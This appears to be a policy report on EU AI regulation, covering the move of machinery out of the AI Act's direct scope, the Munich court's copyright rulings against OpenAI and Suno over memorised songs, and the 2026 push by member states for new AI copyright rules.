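The Commission must make sure that machinery law reflects the AI Act's requirements, but it does not have to copy them word for word. It could, for example, let manufacturers cover AI risks in the risk assessment they already carry out for the whole machine. If the transfer saves companies a lot of money, it will be through choices like this.

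Machinery law will probably leave out some parts of the AI Act. The delegated acts can add requirements on health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as equal treatment. Under the AI Act, a large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the Machinery Regulation leaves penalties to each member state.

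The Parliament and the Council can take up to four months to object, so the Commission has to submit its text by the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Manufacturers will want to see it long before then. If the Commission is late, machines will have left Section A with nothing to replace it, while the duties for lifts and toys will start on 2 August 2028 without any further decision.

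### The eleven laws that stayed in Section A

The laws that stayed cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices. Makers of these products still face the AI Act's high-risk duties directly, but they get a new rule on overlaps.

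Article 2(13) of the amended AI Act lets the Commission limit a particular requirement for a product if the law covering that product gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the delegated acts for this by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start. If it found, for example, that lift law already deals fully with one part of risk management, the maker of an AI system that keeps lift doors from closing on passengers could follow lift law on that point but would still have to meet the AI Act's rules on training data.

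The gains will probably be uneven. The law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to run a quality management system, which the Commission can compare with the AI Act's requirements. Several of the other laws were written before machine learning was common in products and are unlikely to have an equivalent to the AI Act's rules on training data. This limits the relief, but it also means there was little overlap to begin with.

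Three other changes from the presidency's April package became law: the narrower definition of a safety component, the guidelines on combining procedures, and the option for manufacturers to keep certifying their own products when they add AI. Manufacturers can use that option only if they also follow standards that cover all of the AI requirements. Only the proposal to let manufacturers skip risks that their AI system plainly does not pose did not become law.

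Lawmakers also adopted parts of the presidency's more ambitious options. The Commission must ask the standards bodies for standards that serve both sets of rules, which resembles Option B. As in Option C, some risks are excluded, so a product that needs an outside check only because of radio interference, not danger to people, does not make its AI high-risk. This could spare many makers of wireless devices from the high-risk rules. These changes may affect a wider range of companies than the transfer of machinery, which was the most visible concession.

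Köver reports that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, feared the overlap rule would let the Commission take more AI systems out of the Act without new legislation. Under the adopted wording, the Commission can limit specific requirements but cannot remove a product from the Act. Either the Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. BEUC's concern is still partly reasonable, because the Commission itself judges whether two requirements give equivalent protection, and companies will press it to decide that they do.

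### A robot arm before and after the deal

A robot arm on an assembly line might have a camera that monitors the space around it and an AI model, trained by the manufacturer, that stops the arm when a person comes near.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that two laws could cover at once. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to protect people. To be high-risk, it must also need an outside check under machinery law. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning safety systems whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving". Lawyers can dispute whether that describes a model that stopped learning before it left the factory. The example depends on the assumption that it does, since otherwise the vision system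 might not be high-risk at all, with or without the deal.

Before the deal, the manufacturer would have had to follow the new Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 (a correction moved the date from 14 January, IBF Solutions notes). The regulation requires a risk assessment for the whole machine, a technical file, instructions, a declaration of conformity and the CE mark. From 2 August 2027, the AI Act would have added further requirements, such as showing that the training images were representative and having a system to monitor the AI after sale.

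Even then, one conformity assessment, one technical file and one declaration would have covered both laws, but the manufacturer would have had to put more in the file.

Under the deal, the Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, including its outside check for this kind of AI. The AI requirements will follow by 2 August 2028, through the amended Machinery Regulation.

| | Before the deal | After the deal |
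|---|---|---|
| Class under the AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| Source of the detailed AI requirements | AI Act | Machinery Regulation, as the Commission amends it |
| Start of those requirements | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Outside assessment | One procedure covering both laws | One procedure under machinery law |
| Technical file and declaration | One of each, covering both laws | One of each, under machinery law |
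| Duties for the factory using the arm | Human oversight, keeping logs, informing workers | None under the AI Act |
| Fines for a large manufacturer | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | Each member state decides |

The extra year is not a result of the transfer, since the maker of a lift gets the same delay.

The transfer itself removes less duplicate work than the phrase "double regulation" suggests. EUROGIP expects that a manufacturer will no longer need separate assessments for the AI component under the AI Act and for the complete machine, but the AI Act had already combined the two for companies that build both. The clearer gain is that engineers will have one set of definitions. For example, the AI Act requires a provider to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires data on the safety decisions of such software to be available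 for a year. A manufacturer could satisfy both by keeping everything for a year, but it would still have to compare two descriptions of what to record, which the Commission can now merge.

Inspection may also become simpler for machines, because the bodies that check them do not need designation under the AI Act on top of their existing approval. This lowers the risk of a queue for certificates. Bodies that check AI in lifts or toys still have to apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

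In one respect, the manufacturer could be worse off, because the AI Act's grace period for types of system already on the market does not cover the new requirements in machinery law. If machines had remained in Section A, a company that launched its robot arm in 2027 could have kept selling new units of the same model after August 2028 without meeting the high-risk duties. Unless the Commission includes a similar rule in its delegated act, every new unit may have to meet the new requirements from the day they apply.

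The factory that buys the arm also has fewer duties. Before the deal, it would have had to assign trained people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls, and tell workers and their representatives that it was going to use high-risk AI. The Commission does not have to carry over these duties, which fall on the user of a system. Workplace safety law still applies, and German employers must inform the works council when they plan to introduce AI. Workers in a plant without a works council have less protection. The loss of these duties received little attention in the April debate, although it may be the transfer's most direct effect on people who work beside the machine.

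Until standards are available, Ahmadi and Haas (2026), who write for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to assess risks using current technical standards. They also advise them to take the state of science and technology into account, to avoid liability if the arm injures someone. Product liability does not depend on which section of Annex I contains machinery law.

If the manufacturer adds a second camera that only checks finished welds for cracks, the deal will usually make no difference, because such cameras were rarely high-risk even before the deal.

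### The result against the April demand

Merz had promised to free industrial AI from the AI Act "where possible". He kept that promise as worded, since the transfer of machinery was the most the Council had considered. It is harder to say that the deal freed industrial AI, because its rules don't divide industrial AI from other AI.

Markus Richter, the state secretary at the digital ministry, had recommended moving only "industrial regulation", but the deal left some industrial equipment in Section A and moved some household products out of it. Makers of pressure vessels for chemical plants and sensors for explosive atmospheres still face the AI Act directly if they use high-risk AI. The Machinery Regulation covers robot lawnmowers as well as robot arms, so the Act no longer applies directly to the AI safety functions of either.

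The Federation of German Industries (BDI) was satisfied with the deal but wanted more. Its *AI Act Omnibus* describes "concrete relief" but notes that companies in many sectors still face overlapping requirements and that the actual relief depends on how the EU puts the new rules into practice. That assessment is sensible, but the BDI also writes that AI systems under the Machinery Regulation will no longer automatically count as high-risk, which the adopted law does not support. The classification rule still applies to machines, and the Commission will use it in delegated acts to decide which AI systems have to meet the new requirements. A machine builder who took the BDI's claim literally might stop preparing for rules that are still coming.

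Machine builders were relieved, according to the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, which is cited in Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026). The magazine also asked whether the deal was a breakthrough for industrial AI or merely the end of a convenient excuse. The trade fair's article similarly concludes that companies now have a weaker case for blaming regulatory uncertainty when they hold back. They still have some case, because they can't design a product around a delegated act that the Commission hasn't written yet. The AI rules for machine builders may well be less certain now than if machinery had stayed in Section A, where the requirements are already published.

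Critics thought the deal went too far. BEUC told netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights, that machines would escape supervision under the AI Act and that people could be hurt when such products fail. That risk is real for both the robot arm and the lawnmower. But the high-risk duties would not have applied to any regulated product before August 2028, so the transfer creates no gap until then. In April, the TÜV association had warned of a long regulatory vacuum. The binding date in the adopted law directly addresses that warning, and it will be adequate if the Commission keeps to it.

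The deal met the narrow German demand almost completely in form but only partly in substance. Machine builders do not have to comply with a second law, but most of that law's requirements are due to reach them through delegated acts. If those requirements duplicate existing rules, as industry claimed, the delegated acts should add few new burdens; otherwise, many of the same costs should return in 2028.

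### Berlin's line from May to December

Merz treated the matter as a success and as mostly settled. In a 20 May speech to the electrical and digital industry's association, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie (ZVEI)*, Merz (2026) said that Germany had pushed to exempt machines "largely" from the AI Act and could now make full use of AI in this industry. A month later, at the BDI's Tag der Industrie, he dropped the word "largely". He called the change an overdue correction, pointed out Siemens chief executive Roland Busch in the audience, and said that machine building "and other industries" now had a much better chance of using AI.

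Neither speech mentioned that the requirements would return through machinery law. The ZVEI was also an odd audience for the announcement, because many electrical companies make radio equipment, which had stayed in Section A. These companies gain from the overlap rule and the new treatment of radio interference, but Merz did not mention either.

In both speeches he had moved on to other obstacles. At the ZVEI he said that Germany should talk more about data security and less about data protection. He recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, telling him in Davos that Germans did not realise how much potential lay in the data of their medium-sized companies. At the Tag der Industrie he turned to computing power. The government wants to at least double Germany's total computing capacity by 2030 and at least quadruple its capacity for AI and high-performance computing. It is also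 applying to host one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres.

Merz reported that Germany and France had presented a joint definition of European digital sovereignty in mid-June, with criteria for judging it. The two governments want to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology and support European alternatives. This aim fits well with exempting European machine builders from rules, but the work with France is separate and does not depend on the AI Act.

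At the government's Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 November, Merz shook hands with a humanoid robot and said that people must remain at the centre of technological development, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Shake Hands mit Maschine* (2026). He also announced more infrastructure and computing capacity for AI, according to the news report *Merz kündigt Ausbau der KI-Infrastruktur an* (2026).

A task force that coordinates the government's AI policy published a report on the same day. It described AI as the defining general-purpose technology of the century and said Germany had at most 18 months to make the central decisions or fall behind. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for netzpolitik.org, is sceptical of this urgency. Counted from November 2026, the 18 months end in May 2028, about three months before the new AI requirements for machines have to apply. If the task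 force is right about the pace, German manufacturers will have to make their most important decisions about AI before they have any practical experience with the rules for its safety functions.

Economics minister Katherina Reiche used the summit to promote "physical AI", or AI that works through machines, robots and production processes, where she saw a competitive advantage for Germany. Euronews' *Wirtschaftsministerin* (2026) summarises the problem as plenty of industrial knowledge but too little computing power. In April, the dominant explanation had been regulation. Merz had blamed a regulatory straitjacket, and Busch had threatened to invest elsewhere because of it. A shortage of computing power would hold companies back whatever Annex I contained. Both explanations can be true, but the emphasis on computing power makes it less plausible that the AI Act was ever the main obstacle.

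Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said at the summit that Germany would manage its "comeback" only if it embraced AI. For the most capable models, the government now follows what Leisegang calls a dual strategy of relying on American providers for now while supporting the development of European models that could compete with them later. Leisegang doubts this will work, because the government is spending only a fraction of what American companies invest. The dependence may be tolerable for a machine builder, since the model that stops a robot arm can be small and trained on the company's own images. Companies that want general-purpose models to plan production or write control software would be more affected.

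In the next round of deregulation that Leisegang describes, the German government wants to loosen the EU's General Data Protection Regulation so that AI providers can train language models on personal data. Leisegang objects that this contradicts Merz's promise to put people first, and that the largest providers, from the United States and China, would benefit most. The second objection is stronger because it holds even if one accepts the government's goals. Measurements from presses and turbines are often not personal data, so looser rules on personal data would help German machine builders less than they would help companies that train chatbots.

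The BDI is still pressing for less regulatory overlap in the sectors that stayed in Section A. It points to a forthcoming Digital Omnibus and a European package on technological sovereignty as the next opportunities. Its members would have their clearest argument for moving another sector out of Section A if the machinery act kept people safe at lower cost. The Commission has until August 2028 to produce that act.

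## The Munich rulings on GEMA against OpenAI and Suno

Two judgments of the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) shaped the German debate on copyright and AI. GEMA, the collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over song lyrics and the American company Suno over melodies, and largely won both cases. The court held that an AI model that has memorised a song contains a copy of it, and that the exception for text and data mining does not allow that copy. But both rulings depend on output in which the song is recognisable. The court could rule on training in the United States only because of a special provision for collecting societies.

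### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

The judgment against OpenAI of 11 November 2025 concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Conventus Law's *Germany* names three of them: "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. ChatGPT had returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

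The court first had to decide whether the models contained the lyrics. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), judges can establish this by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court then held that memorisation is copying in the legal sense, even if the model holds the text only as probabilities, because the text is in a fixed physical form and people can read it by using the chatbot.

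Förster (2026), a professor who has lectured on the case, divides the ruling into three phases. The mining exception lets a company prepare training data, but it doesn't cover works that the model memorises during training. When people later use the model, the company is liable for output that infringes copyright. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that a user who enters a simple prompt does not take over that liability.

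The court granted GEMA an injunction and damages against two OpenAI companies and ordered them to disclose how they had used the lyrics. It dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice about the mining exception because they considered it clearly inapplicable. Legal scholars disagreed about the exception, however, and a Hungarian court had already referred similar questions.

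### Six songs in Suno's music generator

Suno turns a description or lyrics into finished music within seconds. By May 2024, more than 10 million people had used it. The same chamber of the court ruled against the company on 31 July 2026, in LG München I (2026), this time over the music of six songs rather than their lyrics.

To test the generator, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a general style such as "Schlager" (German popular song). They specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated the same prompt for each song, 338 times in total, and gave the court one recording per song.

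| Song | Identical prompts | What the court heard in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | Same key and tempo, almost identical chorus melody |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | Verse melody matches note for note, with small changes of rhythm |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | Same exchange of question and answer, but different strings and some different notes and chords |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | Nearly identical verse melody over a beat twice as fast |
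| "Rasputin" | 8 | Identical rhythm, with a chorus that sounds like a lower second voice to the original |
| "Mambo No. 5", chorus only | 4 | Largely the same melody and the same alternating bass |

The judges played all the originals and recordings at a hearing on 9 March 2026 and compared the sheet music prepared by the parties' experts. They appointed no expert of their own because the legal test is whether an average listener recognises the original's creative elements, and they counted themselves as average listeners. Suno denied that the songs were original enough for protection, although its own expert found protectable elements in five of the six.

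The evidence is very strong for "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" and weakest for "Daddy Cool", where the court relied more on structure than on matching notes. But GEMA chose the most striking recording for each song. Suno produces two recordings per prompt, so the one of "Atemlos" was probably chosen from about 350. GEMA said that other recordings infringed copyright too, but did not submit them. The court therefore knew that the generator could produce recordings close to these songs, but not how often it did.

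GEMA lost one claim because of that omission. German law gives authors a specific right to make works available online, which requires that people can call up the work whenever they like. The court was not convinced that people could do so if it might take up to 176 attempts. GEMA won instead on a broader right of communication to the public. The judges reasoned that, with 2.2 million visitors in a single month, Suno would reach a public even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close match.

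### Why the court found copies inside the model

Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs, but denied that they were still in the model. It said the recordings resembled the originals because GEMA had entered the full lyrics, whose syllables and stresses dictate the rhythm and the shape of the melody.

The court accepted that words affect how a composer distributes the notes, but not which notes the composer chooses. The same text can become a slow ballad or a fast dance track. The judges also cited a 2025 study in which Roh and colleagues gave Suno's model nonsense words that sounded like famous lyrics, and it still produced music very close to the originals. Suno's explanation is unconvincing on this point, because no set of syllables alone determines the melody of "Forever Young".

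Suno also called the 338 prompts a deliberate provocation. The court replied that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the model, since the probabilities stay the same each time. That is correct, but anyone who keeps only the best of many results will get a closer match than a typical user. This selection affects estimates of how often Suno infringes copyright, but has little bearing on whether the model memorised the songs.

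The company argued that its model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, have too little space to store even 1 per cent of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant, because GEMA had never claimed that the model contained all of the data. Models can memorise some works and not others, and researchers suspect that they are most likely to memorise works that appear many times in the training data.

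The legal argument was about what counts as a copy. Suno said that nobody can point to where a song is in the model, and that no device exists to play parameters. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards much of the original sound but is still a copy. It also mentioned a type of JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture. The music generator itself makes the songs audible, so nobody needs a separate player.

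Unlike an MP3 file, however, Suno's generator doesn't play the same song every time. The court answered that the network always calculates the same probabilities from the same input, and that chance enters only when the system selects from them. Copyright law also doesn't require a copy to be playable more than once. This is a good legal answer, because EU law protects authors against copies "in any form", including temporary ones.

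Suno's legal expert also cited a case in which the EU's Court of Justice denied copyright protection to the taste of a cheese because nobody can define a taste precisely. The Munich judges replied that their case concerned music rather than a cheese spread, and that this precision requirement determines whether something is a work, not whether it is a copy of one.

The judges were less thorough about the evidence. They refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert to examine whether the model contained the songs, partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the recordings. They may well be right about the result, but Suno can challenge the refusal on appeal.

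LG München I acknowledges that scholars also disagree about the legal classification of memorised works, and attributes some of the disagreement to different assumptions about the facts. The court would treat even copies that people can perceive only with special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters, as copies. It cites Raue, for example, for the opposite view. It didn't need to settle the point for these songs, because ordinary users could make them audible.

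### Where the mining exception stops

Suno argued that section 44b, the German exception for commercial text and data mining, covers copying at every stage. The court agreed that the exception applies to AI training in principle, but limited it to copies that a company makes to analyse works.

For example, a company may convert a recording into another format so software can look for patterns in it. The patterns are not protected, and the conversion does little harm to the composer. A copy that remains in the finished model is different because the company no longer needs it for the analysis and users can extract the song from the model.

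Authors can therefore object to a memorised copy even if they never opted out of mining. The parties disputed whether software could find and read the opt-out on GEMA's website, but the court did not have to decide this because the mining exception did not cover the copies.

The exception also did not apply because Suno had no lawful access to the works. It had taken the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier against downloads. A company that licensed its training data, or took it from freely accessible pages, would avoid this problem but would still have to deal with memorisation.

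The court went further and said that if the state of the art does not allow a company to prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This could affect far more companies than Suno, since no provider of a large model can easily prove that its model has memorised nothing. The court did not need such a broad statement to decide the case on the six songs, so an appeal court could drop it and still find for GEMA.

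Suno also argued that a company that meets the AI Act's two copyright duties needs no licences. The court rejected this because the Act leaves copyright law unchanged and the training summary is meant to help rightholders enforce their rights.

Staats cites Dornis as arguing that the mining exception does not cover AI training, and Leistner as arguing that it does. The Munich court takes a position between the two, allowing the preparation of training data but not the copies that remain in the trained model.

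### Who is responsible for the output

Suno argued that GEMA had made the infringing recordings itself by entering the lyrics in breach of its terms of use. The court held Suno responsible because the company had chosen the training data and designed the model, and the prompts had not specified the music. For the same reason, Suno could not rely on the protection EU law gives to services that only host what their users upload.

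This holding is easier to dispute than the finding of memorisation, because someone who enters the title and complete lyrics of "Forever Young" is plainly asking for that song. But Suno could have expected such requests. The court pointed to YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with the generator, and to a Reddit user who was surprised in February 2025 that the generator had started to reject original lyrics. GEMA had sent Suno a formal warning in January 2025.

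Suno must stop using the songs in these ways or pay up to €250,000 for each breach. For four of the songs, it must also disclose its use and the resulting revenue, and pay damages. GEMA did not seek disclosure or damages for "Big in Japan" or "Forever Young", where one of the three co-writers had not signed an agreement with it.

### Training in the United States

Suno trained its model in the United States. German courts can normally hear a copyright case if the infringement took place in Germany, so GEMA relied on section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act. This section lets a collecting society bring all its claims before one court if an infringer has acted in several places. When lawmakers drafted the rule in the 1960s, their example was an event organiser who travels from town to town and plays music without a licence.

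Suno objected that section 131 does not give German courts power over purely foreign acts. The court replied that German law generally derives international jurisdiction from its rules on local jurisdiction, and that the section's text does not require every infringement to take place in Germany. Still, an American technology company is very different from a travelling event organiser, and a higher court could easily read the rule more narrowly.

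Although the Munich court had jurisdiction, it had to apply American law to the training, because EU rules call for the law of the country for which the owner seeks protection. The judges researched that law themselves, partly in the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, and turned down Suno's request for an expert.

The judges found that Suno had copied the songs when it downloaded, converted and backed up the recordings. American law permits some copying as "fair use", depending on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes and the effect on its market. Suno cited two American decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges described training generative models as highly transformative, meaning that it serves a very different purpose from the original works.

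The court denied fair use because the output was substantially similar to the songs. The authors in the two American cases had not shown that the model reproduced their books at any length, so the Munich ruling conflicts with those rulings less than it first appears to. American courts could still see it differently.

The order may also be hard to enforce. LG München I notes in its discussion of jurisdiction that a state may enforce judgments only on its own territory, or abroad with the other state's consent. GEMA can use German fines to put pressure on Suno's business in Germany, but it would need American help to stop copying on servers in the United States.

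Section 131 applies only to collecting societies, so most rightholders, such as a novelist or newspaper suing alone, cannot use it. They could sue in Germany over a copy of the model on a German server or over output that reaches German users, but they would probably have to go to an American court over the training itself.

AI companies may also keep fewer models on German servers. The court found that Suno had made copies under German law because it kept its model on servers in Germany to give users faster access. In April 2026 Suno said it no longer did so, but the court disregarded the statement because it came too late and because only a formal undertaking backed by a penalty would have removed the risk of repetition. A company that keeps its model abroad from the start could avoid this part of the ruling, but it might still be liable for output in Germany.

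### Works that leave no recognisable trace

GEMA could prove its case because the songs were famous. Suno admitted training on them, and anyone could compare its output with the originals. A little-known composer whose song appears once in the training data may never get a recognisable recording out of the generator, although the company copied that song in the same way.

LG München I mentions another method that can be used when the training data is unknown. Researchers can measure the probabilities a model assigns to a passage as it reproduces it, which tend to be high for memorised material. But companies often do not give outsiders access to these probabilities. A court can order a company to disclose how it used a work, as happened with Suno, but GEMA obtained that order only after proving an infringement.

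Better safeguards can make proof even harder. Suno says it now has a filter that reliably blocks original lyrics. This reduces infringing recordings but also prevents the test that GEMA used. As GEMA argued, such a filter does not remove a memorised song from the model.

Staats wants lawmakers to consider rules that make it easier for rightholders to prove that a company used their works. Such rules would help a composer who suspects that a model memorised a song or that a company used it despite an opt-out. But if the company lawfully copied the song for analysis and the model retained only general patterns, the composer has no claim for either the training or the output under the Munich court's approach. For many authors, the main obstacle may therefore be the lack of a claim rather than the difficulty of proof. Riesenhuber, whom Staats cites, would treat output based on such patterns as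 a collective reproduction of all the works behind it, but Staats concedes that current law does not clearly support this view.

### The appeals and other courts

Both judgments come from a lower court. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary, lists the OpenAI case as pending before the Higher Regional Court of Munich, which would also hear an appeal by Suno. GEMA can enforce the injunctions against Suno before the judgment becomes final if it provides security of €150,000 for each of the four prohibitions.

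The German decision most favourable to AI developers came from the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg on 10 December 2025. The court ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training. LAION had downloaded a photograph to check whether it matched its description, and the court held that the mining exceptions cover such copying. But the case did not involve a model that had memorised the photograph. The Munich judges cited the Hamburg ruling to support their view that companies may copy works to prepare training data, so the two decisions are compatible.

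The EU's Court of Justice could change how all German courts apply copyright law to AI when it decides *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a case from Hungary. The case was still awaiting judgment when the Munich court ruled on Suno at the end of July 2026. If the Court of Justice extended the text and data mining exceptions to everything that remains in a model, GEMA would lose the basis for its claims about memorised copies. Companies would need licences even for the preparatory copying that the courts in Munich and Hamburg allow if it ruled that the exceptions don't cover AI training.

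## The November 2026 appeal by fifteen states for new copyright law

On 20 November 2026, at a meeting of EU culture ministers in Brussels, Germany and fourteen other member states asked the European Commission to propose new copyright rules as soon as possible. Wolfram Weimer, Germany's federal commissioner for culture and the media, led the appeal. The fifteen governments want authors and other rightholders to receive fair payment when AI companies use their works, but they left most of the difficult choices to the Commission.

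### The Parliament's resolution on the Voss report

The European Parliament had argued for new legislation eight months earlier. On 10 March it adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI, based on a report by Axel Voss, a German member from Merz's CDU. The resolution received 460 votes, well over half of the Parliament's 720 seats, so a legislative proposal along these lines would start with good prospects there. The resolution does not oblige the Commission to propose anything.

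The Council of the EU's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026), a note that eight governments wrote for a ministers' meeting in May, quotes several passages from the Parliament's text. In them, the Parliament complains that AI providers break existing law by ignoring opt-outs, using pirated copies and failing to seek licences. It also complains that "current copyright law is insufficient" for licensing works to AI companies. It therefore wants an additional legal framework that clarifies the licensing rules, makes providers cooperate with rightholders and restores the rightholders' bargaining power.

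These complaints need different remedies. Downloading pirated books is already illegal, so the authors mainly need evidence and a court that will hear them. But where the mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 directive allows the copying, only new legislation could make companies pay. The resolution obscures this difference by listing the "unauthorised collection of works from the internet" among the violations, although the exception makes some of this collection lawful.

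The economic figures in the resolution also don't measure how much income authors have lost to AI. They put the cultural sector at about 4 per cent of EU value added and 6.9 per cent of GDP. Value added and GDP measure almost the same thing, so the two figures must use different definitions of the sector.

The resolution's most dramatic claim is that AI-generated content could gradually replace human creation and become an "existential risk to European society and democracy", partly by making truth and falsehood harder to tell apart. Better copyright law would do little about this last problem, because paying creators properly does not help people spot fake news reports.

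On 26 March, sixteen days after this vote, the Parliament also voted that the AI Act should no longer apply directly to whole groups of products. Germany was therefore not alone in wanting both lighter rules for manufacturers and stricter copyright rules for AI providers.

### Spain's initiative in the Council

Spain raised AI and copyright with other governments before Germany did. In May 2025, Spain, Hungary, Italy and Portugal brought the subject before the culture ministers, and France spoke in support, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2025). Germany did not take part, perhaps because Merz's government had been in office for only a week. The title of the four states' item mentioned "ensuring transparency under the AI Act", which suggests that they mostly wanted to make existing law work.

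A year later Spain had seven partners: Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia. In a note for the meeting of 12 May 2026, the eight states called for a "thorough assessment" of EU copyright law and a discussion of possible proposals, but did not yet ask for a new law.

The Spanish culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, named three legal issues at the meeting. Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI* describes them neutrally, as clarifying the scope of Article 4, clarifying the conditions for training AI on protected works, and making AI models more transparent. GESAC (2026), the umbrella group of European authors' societies, gives a more pointed version:

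- Article 4 should cover only certain acts of copying. A broad reading could conflict with the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive and the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty.
- The law should clarify which of an author's exclusive rights a generative AI service uses.
- Transparency duties should go beyond those in the AI Act.

The first of these points rests on the three-step test. Both the 2001 directive and the Berne Convention allow exceptions only in special cases, and only if the exception does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's interests. Composers can argue that the exception fails this test if a music generator is trained on their songs for free and then competes with those songs. This argument is serious, but the opt-out weakens it because composers who opt out can still sell licences for training. The argument is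 strongest where opt-outs do not work in practice.

*AI and Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the debate lasted nearly an hour. Agence Europe reports that all the governments that spoke supported Spain. Portugal wanted transparency and fair remuneration, Latvia said the current rules do not deal with generative models, and Croatia called for a "fast and targeted" revision. But ministers who dislike an item of this kind can stay silent, so the debate is better evidence of wide interest than of unanimity. France took little part, and its culture minister was absent.

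Spain had raised the topic under "any other business", where ministers can discuss a subject but do not vote. The Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2026) record only that the Council "took note" of the information.

Henna Virkkunen, answering for the Commission, said it was well aware that authors have difficulty controlling the use of their works and obtaining fair remuneration. As part of its evaluation of the 2019 directive, the Commission was examining the exceptions, including the one for mining, and the rules on online platforms and remuneration. Agence Europe quotes her as "willing to consider new measures". GESAC understood her to have acknowledged that additional measures "are needed", which is a much stronger commitment.

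In May, the Commission also called for evidence on the review of the 2019 directive, the problems of enforcing copyright as technology changes, and possible solutions. By early July, 432 organisations had replied, according to the *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026) by the Authors' Rights Initiative, a German alliance of authors' groups that was itself a respondent. The total does not indicate how many of the organisations want stronger copyright.

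### From eleven signatories to fifteen

By November Germany had taken the lead from Spain, and the request had become firmer. On 17 November Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported that Germany and ten other countries were urging the Commission to propose new legislation. Two days later Burnod (2026), in *IA et droit d’auteur*, expected twelve states to make the request. Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, counted fifteen when the ministers met on 20 November. These counts are consistent if governments were still joining that week.

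The figure of thirteen comes from early December. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), based partly on reporting by the news agency AFP, says that thirteen countries, at Germany's initiative, called for a revision that would oblige AI companies to pay creators. 24 Orë's *Trembëdhjetë vende të BE-së kërkojnë që kompanitë e inteligjencës artificiale të paguajnë* (2026), from Albania, dates their request to a Thursday, apparently 3 December. The request was therefore probably a separate step, two weeks after the ministers' meeting. If so, at least two of the original fifteen did not join it.

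Schlinger names Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands and Spain as signatories, and Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, adds Poland. The five other sponsors of the May note, Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia, are obvious candidates for the remaining nine, but their support for an assessment in May does not show that they wanted legislation in November.

France seems to have committed itself late. Burnod reports that on 19 November French rightholder organisations were still pressing President Emmanuel Macron and members of his government to support a European initiative. Signing was a big change from May, when France had said very little. Of the signatories, only Germany has more weight in a vote.

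Romania is not on the list of signatories, but it spoke in favour of the appeal at the meeting, according to Ministerul Culturii's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a statement from its culture ministry. The ministry describes the initiative as Germany's and does not say that Romania signed it. Romania wanted effective protection for creators, real transparency about the works used in training, and a fair balance between protecting creative work and supporting innovation.

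Other governments may have had reasons for not signing that have little to do with copyright. Ireland was chairing the Council, and the chair normally tries to act as a neutral broker. A culture minister may also need the agreement of a justice or economics ministry before signing, which can take longer than the few days between the first press report and the meeting. These are only plausible guesses, and without a public explanation from each of the twelve governments, nobody can tell how many object to new copyright law and how many did not sign in time.

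### What the governments asked for

Hesse describes four demands in his summary of the German announcement. He clearly attributes only the demand for payment to the fifteen states together. He presents the others, on transparency, enforcement and access, as part of Weimer's position.

The central demand is fair payment. Weimer said that creative diversity must not be "a free raw material for the AI industry" and that anyone who uses creative work must pay for it appropriately. The wording leaves open whether companies would pay for training or for what their systems generate, who would set the price, and whether an author could still refuse.

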